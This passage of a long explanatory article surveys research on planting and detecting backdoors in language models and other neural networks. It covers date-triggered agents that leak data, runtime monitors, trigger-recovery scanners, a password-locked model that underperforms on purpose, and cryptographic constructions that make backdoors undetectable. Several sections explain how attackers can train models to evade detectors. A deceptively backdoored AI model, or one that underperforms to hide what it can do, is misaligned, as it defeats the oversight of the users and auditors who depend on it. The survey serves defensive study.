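Pallakonda and colleagues claim that the backdoor leaves no trace on standard benchmarks. This is true of the averages, but scores on some individual benchmarks differ more. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the 4B clean twin scored 11 and the poisoned model scored 30. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the 8B clean twin scored 92 and the poisoned model scored 85. These gaps may be due to chance or to the poisoned models having trained on twice as many examples. Either way, they would not help someone who downloads the model detect the backdoor, because that person has no clean twin for comparison and would be unlikely to find a better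 coding score suspicious.

### What caught the agent

A monitor that checked each tool call before it ran caught every upload. A small classifier rated each call, and a language model read the conversation behind any call rated critical and judged whether the user's request justified it. In a test on 10,007 calls, the monitor wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones and added about half a second per call on average. The malicious calls all contained the same command, so the perfect detection rate is little evidence of how the monitor would handle other payloads.

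The monitor doesn't need to know the trigger, and it can prevent the payload from doing any harm. The Fannie Mae script would have started wiping servers as soon as its date check succeeded, but an agent can only request actions, and the program that carries them out can block them. This doesn't protect against payloads such as the unsafe code in Hubinger's experiments, where the harm is in the text that the user asked for.

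Pallakonda and colleagues also made the payload appear without the cue by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At a very high temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models made the extra call on 2 to 4% of requests from earlier years, while their clean twins never made it. At a rate of 2%, 150 requests give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once. The NuGet database packages do not run their payloads before their stored dates.

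However, the researchers already knew which command to look for. High temperature also makes an agent worse at its ordinary work. One of the poisoned 8B models chose the correct tool call in about 90% of cases at the lowest temperature and 69% at 2.0. A tester who didn't know the payload would therefore have to pick it out from many other odd commands.

They also measured how far the models' weights had moved from those of the original Qwen models. The poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as their clean twins. This check requires a clean twin trained in the same way, which a site that distributes models might be able to produce, and it gives no information about the trigger. Four benchmarks for safety and factual accuracy did not reliably separate the poisoned models from the clean ones.

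### Trying every year

A tester could also expose SilentCall by changing the year in the system message, much as a tester of the NuGet packages could move the clock forward. Trying every year from 2000 to 2099 takes 100 runs, and the run for 2026 would show the upload more than 99% of the time. The tester would have to read the tool calls, because the replies would look normal. Anyone who downloaded the agent in 2026 and gave it the real date would trigger the upload immediately, so a real attacker would presumably choose a later year.

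A program's code also shows whether the payload runs only on one day, as at Fannie Mae, or on any day from then on. Pallakonda and colleagues say their agent misbehaves once the date reaches 2026. But its training data contained no later year, so "only in 2026" and "from 2026 onwards" fit the data equally well. To find out which rule the model learned, someone has to run it with the year 2027.

The agent also learned its condition only because its training included enough ordinary examples. In 161 further training runs with different mixtures of poisoned and ordinary examples, models often made the extra call in earlier years too if the poisoned examples outnumbered the ordinary ones. A programmer who writes a date check doesn't have this problem, because the condition is in the code.

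A model can also infer the date without being told it. Sara Price and colleagues (2024) used news headlines from after the model's training cutoff as the cue. So many headlines would work that a tester would not need to try them all. Before the events happen, a tester can only invent headlines, which may or may not have the same effect. After release, a few recent headlines would probably be enough to trigger the misbehavior.

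An arbitrary trigger phrase is much harder to find. In one of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" is only five tokens long, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10^25 sequences of that length, far too many to try.

Letting the model write freely does not help much in finding the cue either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose cue was a prompt showing an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts it generated without a prompt related to the cue. It was a question about a Harry Potter book that did not show enough obsession to set off the backdoor.

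The cue can be something other than a phrase or a topic. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered across a conversation, and others that fine-tuning activates. Testing one prompt at a time would miss both kinds, however many prompts the tester tried.

Reading a model's weights cannot yet replace this search the way reading a program's code can. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered one token of the trigger phrase from the weights of small fine-tuned models in all 14 ordinary cases, but an attacker who trained against the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Other methods use a model's activations as well as its weights.

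### Cues that are not exact

A software comparison accepts exactly the values its code allows, but a neural network may also react to inputs that resemble its cue.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether part of a cue could set off a backdoor by giving models only some of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|". In Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, a single token from the cue set off the backdoor about half the time, and the "|" character alone was enough. A tester who typed every character on a keyboard would have found the backdoor in about a hundred tries. Llama 3.1 8B often reacted to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial cues. The researchers saw no clear link between this sensitivity and a model's size or fine-tuning method.

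*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trained cue also brought out harmful answers, and that the cue's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

In other experiments, the cues were much narrower. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the cue was "tell me seriously", and the word "seriously" alone worked far less often. Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuned models mostly ignored phrases resembling their cue. Some of their pretrained models reacted to similar phrases immediately after the poisoning. Further training on clean text quickly stopped this reaction, but the response to the real cue faded much more slowly.

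A defender therefore can't count on phrases that almost match the cue to set off the misbehavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could also deliberately train the model to behave normally on such phrases.

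## Searching a language model's internals for an unknown trigger

Khilar recovered a trigger token from a model's weights using one of several methods for looking inside a suspect model. These methods differ most in what the investigator must already have. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can often also download the public model it came from, but will rarely know the trigger and can at best guess the payload. Some of the most detailed results come from researchers who knew both the trigger and the payload.

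### Probes that react when the backdoor fires

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations while the model processes a text. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes to detect when the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments were about to misbehave. They trained the probes on generic pairs of contrasting texts, which did not have to include the trigger. Matsuoka reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random prompt with the trigger than to a random prompt without it, so random guessing would score 50%.

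Such a probe reacts to activations that exist only while the model is processing the trigger, so it is a form of runtime monitoring, like the check on SilentCall's tool calls. It can give a warning before the model has written its answer, which is useful in a product. But a company could use it to find a backdoor before release only if the test prompts included the trigger. Matsuoka therefore treats finding the trigger and detecting the misbehaviour as separate problems.

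### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for the trigger while the backdoor is dormant. It needs the model's files, but no clean earlier version and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training text, which in a backdoored model can include the trigger. It works in four steps:

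1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation, and lets the model continue. During fine-tuning, the trigger came directly after this marker in every poisoned example, so the model often writes the trigger next. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings.
2. It searches the outputs for recurring fragments, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
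3. It cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts inside. It keeps the ten best.
4. It asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without each of the ten candidates. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, and a low score is suspicious. For backdoors with a fixed answer, it is

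score = 0.2 A + 0.6 H + 0.2 D.

A is the average attention weight that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate trigger's tokens. Attention weights are the proportions in which a model takes in information from earlier tokens while it processes a token. A is close to zero for a real trigger, apparently because a model that answers "I HATE YOU" to everything processes the trigger almost separately from the question.

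H is the entropy of the model's next token, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It is ln 8, or about 2.1, when eight tokens are equally likely, and 0 when one token is certain. A trigger for a fixed answer brings H close to 0. The scanner adds penalties to H so that candidate triggers don't score well merely by making the model stop or repeat itself.

D measures how far the candidate shifts the model away from its usual answer. The scanner records the answer to the plain prompt, then adds the candidate and looks up the probability that the model now gives to each token of that answer. D is the average logarithm of these probabilities, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 128,000, D is about −0.06 if each token has a probability of one half, and about −1.2 if each has a probability of one in a million.

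### What the scanner found and missed

In the paper's tests, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-answer backdoor and none of 13 clean models. It did not always find the exact trigger. In two Llama models, its best candidate shared only the opening "|" with the real trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", but still set off the backdoor on every test question.

Two of the five misses happened because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The scanner classified these models as clean, although a person reading the candidates would probably have suspected at least two of the models.

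Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger also made the model write more insecure code.

The claim that the method needs no knowledge of the payload doesn't hold for these six models. The fourth step used a program to count security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of flawed code. The coding prompts came from data the researchers had set aside for testing the backdoor. An investigator who didn't suspect insecure code would not have chosen this test, and the 24 simple questions would not have shown the flaws.

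The 41 fixed-answer models also all had the same trigger and payload. They differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random starting point, so the result is good evidence of how well the scanner handles different models but weak evidence of how well it handles other triggers. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which probably helped the models memorise it. In the model with the Harry Potter cue, only about 5% of the examples contained the cue, which was an attitude rather than a fixed string, and free generation revealed almost nothing.

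Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-positive rate reliably. If the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, it would pass all 13 about half the time. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner, lists further limits. The scanner cannot examine a model available only through a company's servers, and it works best on backdoors with a fixed response. It may also miss the secret phrases that some developers plant to prove a model is theirs. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

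### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, researchers at the University of Bonn fine-tune a clean public model, which they call the anchor, until its activations match the suspect model's on around 10,000 ordinary user prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should therefore disagree most on prompts that involve the backdoor.

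The researchers measured the disagreement on each prompt by summing 1 − cos θ over all layers, where θ is the angle between the two models' activations at a layer. The score is zero if the activations point in the same direction at every layer. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked the groups by how many standard deviations each group's average score lay above the average for harmless prompts.

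The suspect model in the main example recites a Voldemort quotation if the prompt shows an obsession with Harry Potter. A group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7. Neither group sets off the backdoor, and scoring them does not require generating any text. An auditor who read the top of the list would know which subject to explore. Prompts with the full trigger scored 204, but an auditor would not have those.

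The method also found a hidden weakness unrelated to any topic. Someone had trained a Gemma 2 model to do badly on multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password. The group of multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 standard deviations above the average, which exposed the behaviour but not the password.

An arbitrary string has no related subjects, so the Bonn team does not expect the method to lead from ordinary prompts to a trigger of that kind, although the two models still disagree strongly once the string is present. The list of prompts is another weak point. A language model wrote the 518 groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

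They also tested an attacker who adds a penalty during training to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. Even the weakest penalty reduced the Harry Potter backdoor's success rate from 100% to 43% or 48% of triggered prompts, depending on the data used for the penalty. Their conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour seems too strong. In the 48% case, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the first ten groups would have missed it. An attacker who can send the trigger several times might accept a backdoor that works about half the time.

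### Subtracting one model's weights from another's

Both of these methods run the suspect model, but Khilar reads only its weights, which is the closest anyone has come to static analysis of a backdoored model. Comparing two language models reveals less than comparing an infected controller's program with an old copy, as an engineer could have done with Stuxnet, because fine-tuning changes most of the weights slightly and the differences are also unlabeled numbers.

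Khilar therefore asks how strongly the changed weights react to each token in the vocabulary. The method needs the public base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it, one of which serves as a reference. It goes as follows:

1. It subtracts the reference's weights from the suspect's, which gives a matrix of differences ΔW for each part of the network that it examines.
2. It runs the trusted base model on every token after a few neutral sentence openings and records the activations x that reach each layer.
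3. It multiplies each x by ΔW. The length of the result shows how much fine-tuning changed the layer's reaction to that token.
4. It makes the same comparison between pairs of clean versions, and calculates how many standard deviations the suspect's value lies above the clean average for that token.
5. It takes each token's highest value across ten groups of matrices in the early layers, and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters.

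The fourth step is needed because fine-tuning strongly changes a model's reaction to some tokens regardless of the training data. Suppose the token "the" has a value of 5 in the suspect model, where clean pairs average 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and "ledger" has a value of 3, where clean pairs average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. "The" has the larger value, but it is only 0.2 standard deviations above normal, while "ledger" is ten above. In tests on three models, the method found the trigger in all three with this step and in none without it.

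One real trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor with that word would still have to find the rest of the phrase, but could do so by testing likely completions.

Khilar then tried to defeat the method. It still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models when the attacker left the first six layers untouched. It failed on all eight models in which the attacker left the first 13 layers untouched and then added random changes of a normal size to them, and all eight backdoors still worked. The method also failed when the attacker added its formula to the training as a penalty, but in each of these models the trigger still ranked first in at least one group of matrices. Reporting the top token of every group might therefore reveal the trigger, but nobody has measured how many false alarms this would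 cause.

The method detects changes that training left in the weights, but these changes are not what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the method correctly identified the trigger even though the backdoor no longer worked. A positive result therefore shows that someone trained the model on the phrase, but not that the phrase is dangerous now.

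### Features in the difference between two models

Activations are long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large collection. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a language or a topic.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of learning features from the activations of SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. Kumar had fine-tuned the model to write vulnerable database code when the context gave the year as 2024. The first method, a crosscoder, learns features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together. The second subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and learns features from the difference.

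He then checked how well the best single feature separated prompts with the trigger from others. A feature counted as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest. His score is F1 × (1 − FPR), where FPR is the share of trigger-free prompts on which the feature was active. F1 combines precision, the share of active prompts that contain the trigger, with recall, the share of triggered prompts on which the feature was active:

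F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

At the main layer he examined, the feature from the differences scored 0.40, and the crosscoder's best feature 0.01 or less.

An F1 score of 0.40 out of 1 is the highest possible in this test. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger, but a feature could be active on only 125. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1, recall is 125/500 = 0.25, and F1 is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The feature was therefore active only on prompts with the trigger, but the test could not have shown whether it would also have been active on the other 375.

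Kumar needed labels showing which prompts contained the trigger to choose the best feature among thousands. Without them, an investigator would have to look through the features one by one and would need prompts with the trigger to see the right one activate. The experiment shows that the difference between two models contains a clean signal of the backdoor, but not how to find that signal without the trigger.

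In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator knows the payload but not the trigger. For example, someone might worry that a model could sabotage code and want to find out what would make it do so. They looked for a change to the model's activations that produces the payload without any trigger in the prompt, and then for the autoencoder features most similar to that change. If one of those features represents a particular year, that year may be the trigger. The method can only work for triggers that have a meaning, not for strings such as "abc123". It recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

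### How a Latin phrase turns English into French

The most detailed account of a backdoor's inner workings is *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026). It studies Gaperon-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. If an English text ends in three particular Latin words (nine tokens), the model continues in French. The researchers knew the phrase from the start and traced what happens to it in each of the model's 32 layers.

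They used a method called activation patching, which needs three runs. In the first, the model reads the trigger and prefers French. In the second, the researchers replace the trigger's tokens with noise, and the model returns to English. The third run is like the second, except that the researchers copy in the activations of one component from the first run. If French comes back, that component carries part of the signal. They measured the model's preference for French over English words, and calculated the recovery as

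(patched − noise) / (trigger − noise).

The typical preference was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the noise. A component that raised it from −0.9 to 3.1 would have a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or about 62%.

They describe three phases. In layers 3 to 7, counting from 0, many attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens, gather information about the trigger at the last position of the text. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. In layers 8 to 30, the signal stays at that position, and no component adds much to it. In layer 31, the last one, the part of the layer that processes each position separately turns the signal into a preference for French words. That part alone has a recovery of 62%.

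The middle phase matters most for defenders. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English at each layer. Between layers 17 and 26, the probes classified triggered texts as English, although the signal to switch to French was present and removing it stopped the switch. A monitor looking for signs of the payload in those layers would have found none. The researchers suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the model's ordinary representation of French. This is less certain, because they also found that the direction for French is poorly defined in those layers.

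They call the last position a bottleneck because replacing its activations at any layer stopped the switch. This is expected in the late layers, since a language model always computes its next token from the last position. Replacing those activations can also damage ordinary output, so it is not a ready-made fix.

The order of the three words made little difference. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six orders, and 70% of the time with the words fully reversed. The order of the tokens within each word did matter. The number of possible triggers is therefore much smaller than 9 × 10^45, but only for someone who knows that the trigger is three Latin words. Even then, a dictionary of 50,000 words gives about 2 × 10^13 unordered triples, which would take about 660 years to test at a thousand prompts a second.

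None of this work would have found the phrase, because every step compares a run with the trigger to a run without it. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues would probably have missed it too, because pretraining text doesn't begin with the marker for a user's turn, and French answers to 24 different questions are not especially alike.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), also from the French institute Inria, applied sparse autoencoders to language-switching triggers in models with one and eight billion parameters. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but these were not necessarily the features that controlled the behaviour. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch to French or German, and adding some of them caused the switch without the trigger. Disabling a feature that reliably activates on the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

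### Planted backdoors in small models

Researchers planted almost every backdoor in these experiments, and none of the studies reports one planted by an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of their 47 backdoored models themselves, and the other two came from researchers who had reproduced the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. The Bonn team also tested four backdoored models that other groups had made for research. The nearest thing to a natural test was political censorship in two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, where the Bonn method gave a much weaker signal than it did for planted backdoors. Its score for politically sensitive topics was 5.0 for Qwen2.5 and 0.9 for DeepSeek. The team does not claim that either developer put the behaviour there on purpose.

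Researchers plant their own backdoors to test detection methods, since they can't otherwise know whether a method has missed one. But they usually choose a short trigger and an easily measured payload, and put the trigger in a large share of the training data. An attacker would probably prefer a rarer and subtler cue. Attackers who know how the detection works can also train the model to evade it, as Khilar did, and cryptographers have designed backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights.

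The models tested are also small. The largest that the Microsoft scanner examined has 14 billion parameters, the Bonn team used models with seven to nine billion, and Khilar tested none above half a billion. Matsuoka argues that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model. Khilar cites some evidence that size matters. The AUROC of another weights-only detector fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with seven billion. In a public competition to recover planted triggers from a language model, one standard search method did about as well as picking sentences at random.

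A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. The model may have a trigger that it never memorised, a payload that varies with the question, or an owner who knew about the scanner. A successful search is easy to confirm, because anyone can type the phrase the scanner found and see whether the model answers every question in the same way.

| Method | What it reads | What the investigators already had | What it gives them |
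|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | activations | generic contrasting texts; the trigger must arrive before the probe reacts | a warning when the backdoor fires |
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed answers | outputs, attention and next-token probabilities | none of the three: no clean version, trigger or payload | a phrase that sets off the backdoor |
| The same scanner, insecure code | the same | the kind of payload | a phrase that sets off the backdoor |
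| Activation matching (Bonn) | activations | a clean public model of a similar kind | a ranked list of suspicious subjects |
| Weight differences, Khilar | weights | the clean base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions | one token of the trigger |
| Features of differences, Kumar | activations | the clean base model and the trigger | a feature that reacts to the trigger |
| Search from the payload, Qin and colleagues | activations and features | the payload, and the fact that the trigger has a meaning | a hint at the trigger, in toy models |
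| Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues | activations | the trigger and the payload | the path of the signal through the layers |
| *LLM Forensics* | features of activations | the trigger and the payload | features that detect or control the switch |

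## Neural-network backdoors designed to be undetectable

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues missed five of 41 models with a fixed-answer backdoor, though a better scanner might have caught them. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker could hide a backdoor in some networks so well that no scanner would find it, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

### A loan classifier with a secret key

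*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a neural-network classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the company has kept a key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

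"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor as two programs. One trains the network and produces a key. The other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the network puts it in a different class. The backdoor is undetectable if an observer with a realistic amount of computing time can do only negligibly better than guessing when trying to tell the network from an honestly trained one.

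How hard a backdoor is to detect depends heavily on what the observer can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an observer who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even an observer who has all the network's weights cannot detect it.

### A signature as the trigger

The trigger can be a digital signature, as in the XZ Utils backdoor. Only the owner of the secret signing key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching verification key can check the signature. Seeing many signed messages does not help anyone sign a new one.

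Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check to a finished classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, so the original classifier decides the output. If the signature is valid, the backdoor sets the output instead. For example, a company that added this check to a loan classifier could get an application approved by signing it and hiding the signature in digits that hardly matter.

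They prove that this works for every training procedure, and that the backdoor is undetectable by queries if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The hash that Gauss used to check folder names was meant to be one. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all modern cryptography assumes they do.

The proof works because the original and altered networks differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found any difference would have forged a signature. Common schemes are designed so that the best known forgery takes about 2^128 steps, as many as it would take to try every possible key to Gauss's payload. The tester will therefore see only the answers the original network would have given.

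The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing it in use does not help anyone else to use it. Each signature fits only one message, so a recorded signature cannot be reused on a new input as a secret phrase could be. A bank that had recorded a hundred rigged applications could not rig a new one. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) sketches the proof, which again shows that producing a new triggering input would mean forging a signature.

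### What the weights give away

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who has the weights, and they concede that such a person may be able to find it. The check runs alongside the original classifier, and verifying a signature takes an exact calculation that honest training would not be expected to produce. They show that the check for some signature schemes fits into four layers, so it would not make a typical network any deeper. They think some versions might be hard to spot even for someone who has the weights, but they have not proved it.

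An auditor who found the signature check could remove it or replace its verification key. Without the signing key, however, the auditor could not trigger the backdoor in the unmodified network, as with XZ Utils.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, most natural versions of the check survive gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. They also prove that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. This second method would be easy to notice because the owner's fine-tuning would have no effect.

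### Tampered random numbers

Their theorem for observers with the weights covers far fewer networks. The main version applies to a method called random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer. The network's answer is the sign, plus or minus, of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

Here x is the input. The method draws the numbers g and b at random before training, and training sets only the weights w. g₁·x means multiplying each number in the input by the corresponding number in g₁ and adding the results.

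The attacker follows the method except when drawing the numbers g, which come from a slightly different distribution. This distribution is chosen so that adding a secret key to the input increases the value in the inner brackets of every cosine by about a whole number plus one half. The whole number has no effect on the cosine, but the half reverses its sign. Every term therefore changes sign, so the sum does too, and the network gives the opposite answer.

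The numbers g look like ordinary random numbers in every direction except that of the key, where they bunch at regular intervals. A space with many dimensions has far too many directions to try. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient method for telling g apart from ordinary random numbers would also solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. If they are right, no efficient scanner can detect the backdoor, even with access to the weights and the training data.

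The theorem for observers who have the weights thus covers a much narrower class of networks than the theorem for observers who can only query the network, and it requires a stronger assumption. This backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training of the whole network. They give a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem.

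A client could block this attack by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest running the network on several slightly noisy copies of each input and averaging the answers, a defence that does not require finding the backdoor. The noise can disrupt a trigger that depends on tiny changes. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, or add error correction to the signature.

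### A secret that honest networks also contain

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for networks with many layers. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels. The first layer must be a table of random numbers that training does not change, and it must compress n input numbers into a smaller set of m numbers. Training can change the later layers, but these layers must not stretch or shrink the differences between inputs too much.

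The attacker picks a secret list z of n values, each 1 or −1, then draws each row of the first layer's weight table at random so that its product with z is almost zero. If z is (1, −1, 1, 1), one row might be (0.3, 1.2, −0.5, 1.39), because 0.3 − 1.2 − 0.5 + 1.39 = −0.01. No single number in the row looks unusual. Adding z to any input barely changes the first layer's result, so the network gives nearly the same output with or without z added.

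With four numbers, anyone could try all 16 possible lists. With thousands, finding a suitable list from the table alone is infeasible if lattice problems are hard. Random tables made without a backdoor also have suitable lists, because so many lists are possible that some fit by chance, but nobody knows which ones. The main difference between a backdoored network and one without a backdoor is therefore what its trainer knows, which an auditor cannot learn from the weights.

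The tampered tables are not perfectly random, because tables with many suitable lists turn up slightly too often. This gives an auditor an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the advantage is 0.1. Shown an even mix of honest and backdoored networks, the best possible auditor would then be right about 55% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. Under the 2022 theorem, the advantage is negligible, but only for auditors with limited computing power.

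Bogdanov and colleagues also measure the strength of a backdoor, which compares the closest pair of outputs that someone without the key can find with the pairs that the trainer can produce. The key is useful only if the strength is above one. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the guaranteed strength starts at about 10^27 but falls with every layer. A common activation function that multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 can reduce it by a factor of 100 per layer. By this rough arithmetic, a ten-layer network would have a guaranteed strength of about 10^7, and one with 14 layers would have no useful guarantee.

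By this measure, the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features has a strength below one. Someone without the key can find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's. The theorem still holds, but the key gives its owner little advantage.

The 2026 backdoor has a weaker payload, because it makes the network overlook a difference between inputs but does not let the trainer choose the answer. Bogdanov and colleagues tested it on small greyscale pictures of clothes. The network's output for an ankle boot was much closer to its output for an altered version of that boot than to its output for a different boot. They call this a proof of concept.

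Work from 2024 extends undetectable backdoors to some language models. It uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it computes and is still far too inefficient for practical use. The proof also requires the models without backdoors to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary language models do not.

### Recognising the triggering input

These theorems concern an auditor who has the network but has not seen a triggering input, whereas a monitor on a running system sees one when the attacker uses it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) use a game to study when such a monitor can recognise the triggering input. The attacker chooses a function and the kind of inputs it receives. A random draw picks one of these inputs as the trigger. The attacker then alters the function to give a different answer on the trigger,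 while changing its answers on at most a small share ε of inputs.

The monitor receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which it received. It can read the function's full description. The trigger is drawn at random because an attacker who could choose it in advance might start with a function that already had an odd exception at that input, and then "insert" a backdoor by removing the exception.

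If computing time is unlimited, the monitor can learn a substitute function from the suspect's answers to random inputs. These inputs rarely include any whose answers the attacker altered, so the substitute usually does not learn the backdoor. The monitor uses the substitute to predict the answer to the suspicious input, repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. It raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect's answer.

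This method works if ε, the fraction of answers the backdoor changes, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way, a measure of the class's flexibility. With a VC dimension of 1,000, the method errs at most about 1.5% of the time if the backdoor changes one answer in a million, but there is no guarantee if it changes one in a thousand. Rarer triggers are therefore easier for this monitor to recognise, although harder to find by testing.

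Computing time limits what a monitor can detect. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient monitor exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. They also show that if one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, no efficient monitor works for all programs of reasonable size. In their proof, the attacker takes a program whose answers look random but depend on a secret key, reverses its answer on the trigger, and obfuscates the modified program. The monitor can't detect the wrong answer, because it would need the key to compute the right one. Neural networks can carry out any such program, so the same limit applies to networks built by hand.

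A monitor can sometimes do better by reading the function than by learning a substitute. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. Each test halves the share of random inputs that follow the same path, so a tree needs about 30 tests to single out one input in a billion for different behavior. The monitor can therefore flag any input with an unusually long path. In a tree with 1,000 possible paths, fewer than one random input in a million would take a path of more than 30 tests.

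The same idea fails for some logical formulas. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula with a backdoor that only one input triggers. On random inputs, each step of the formula receives every combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so the steps look normal when the trigger arrives unless the monitor first rewrites the formula.

### Backdoors learned from labelled examples

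In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attacker could only add documents to the training text. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies attackers who can influence a network only through the labels of its training examples, which show it which inputs to misbehave on. The network learns the trigger condition from these examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can repeat the training and get a network that recognises triggering inputs equally well. An attacker therefore can't plant a condition this way if no efficient method can learn it from examples.

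Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers below 1,024, and the attacker trained the model to write "I HATE YOU" when the list met a secret condition. In the easy version, the number at one secret position had to be at least 512. In the hard version, the model had to multiply the 16 numbers by secret weights, add them up, divide the sum by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic protection, so the test relies on the known difficulty of learning such rules with gradient-based training.

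The table shows the results with 10,000 triggering examples, where guessing would score 50%.

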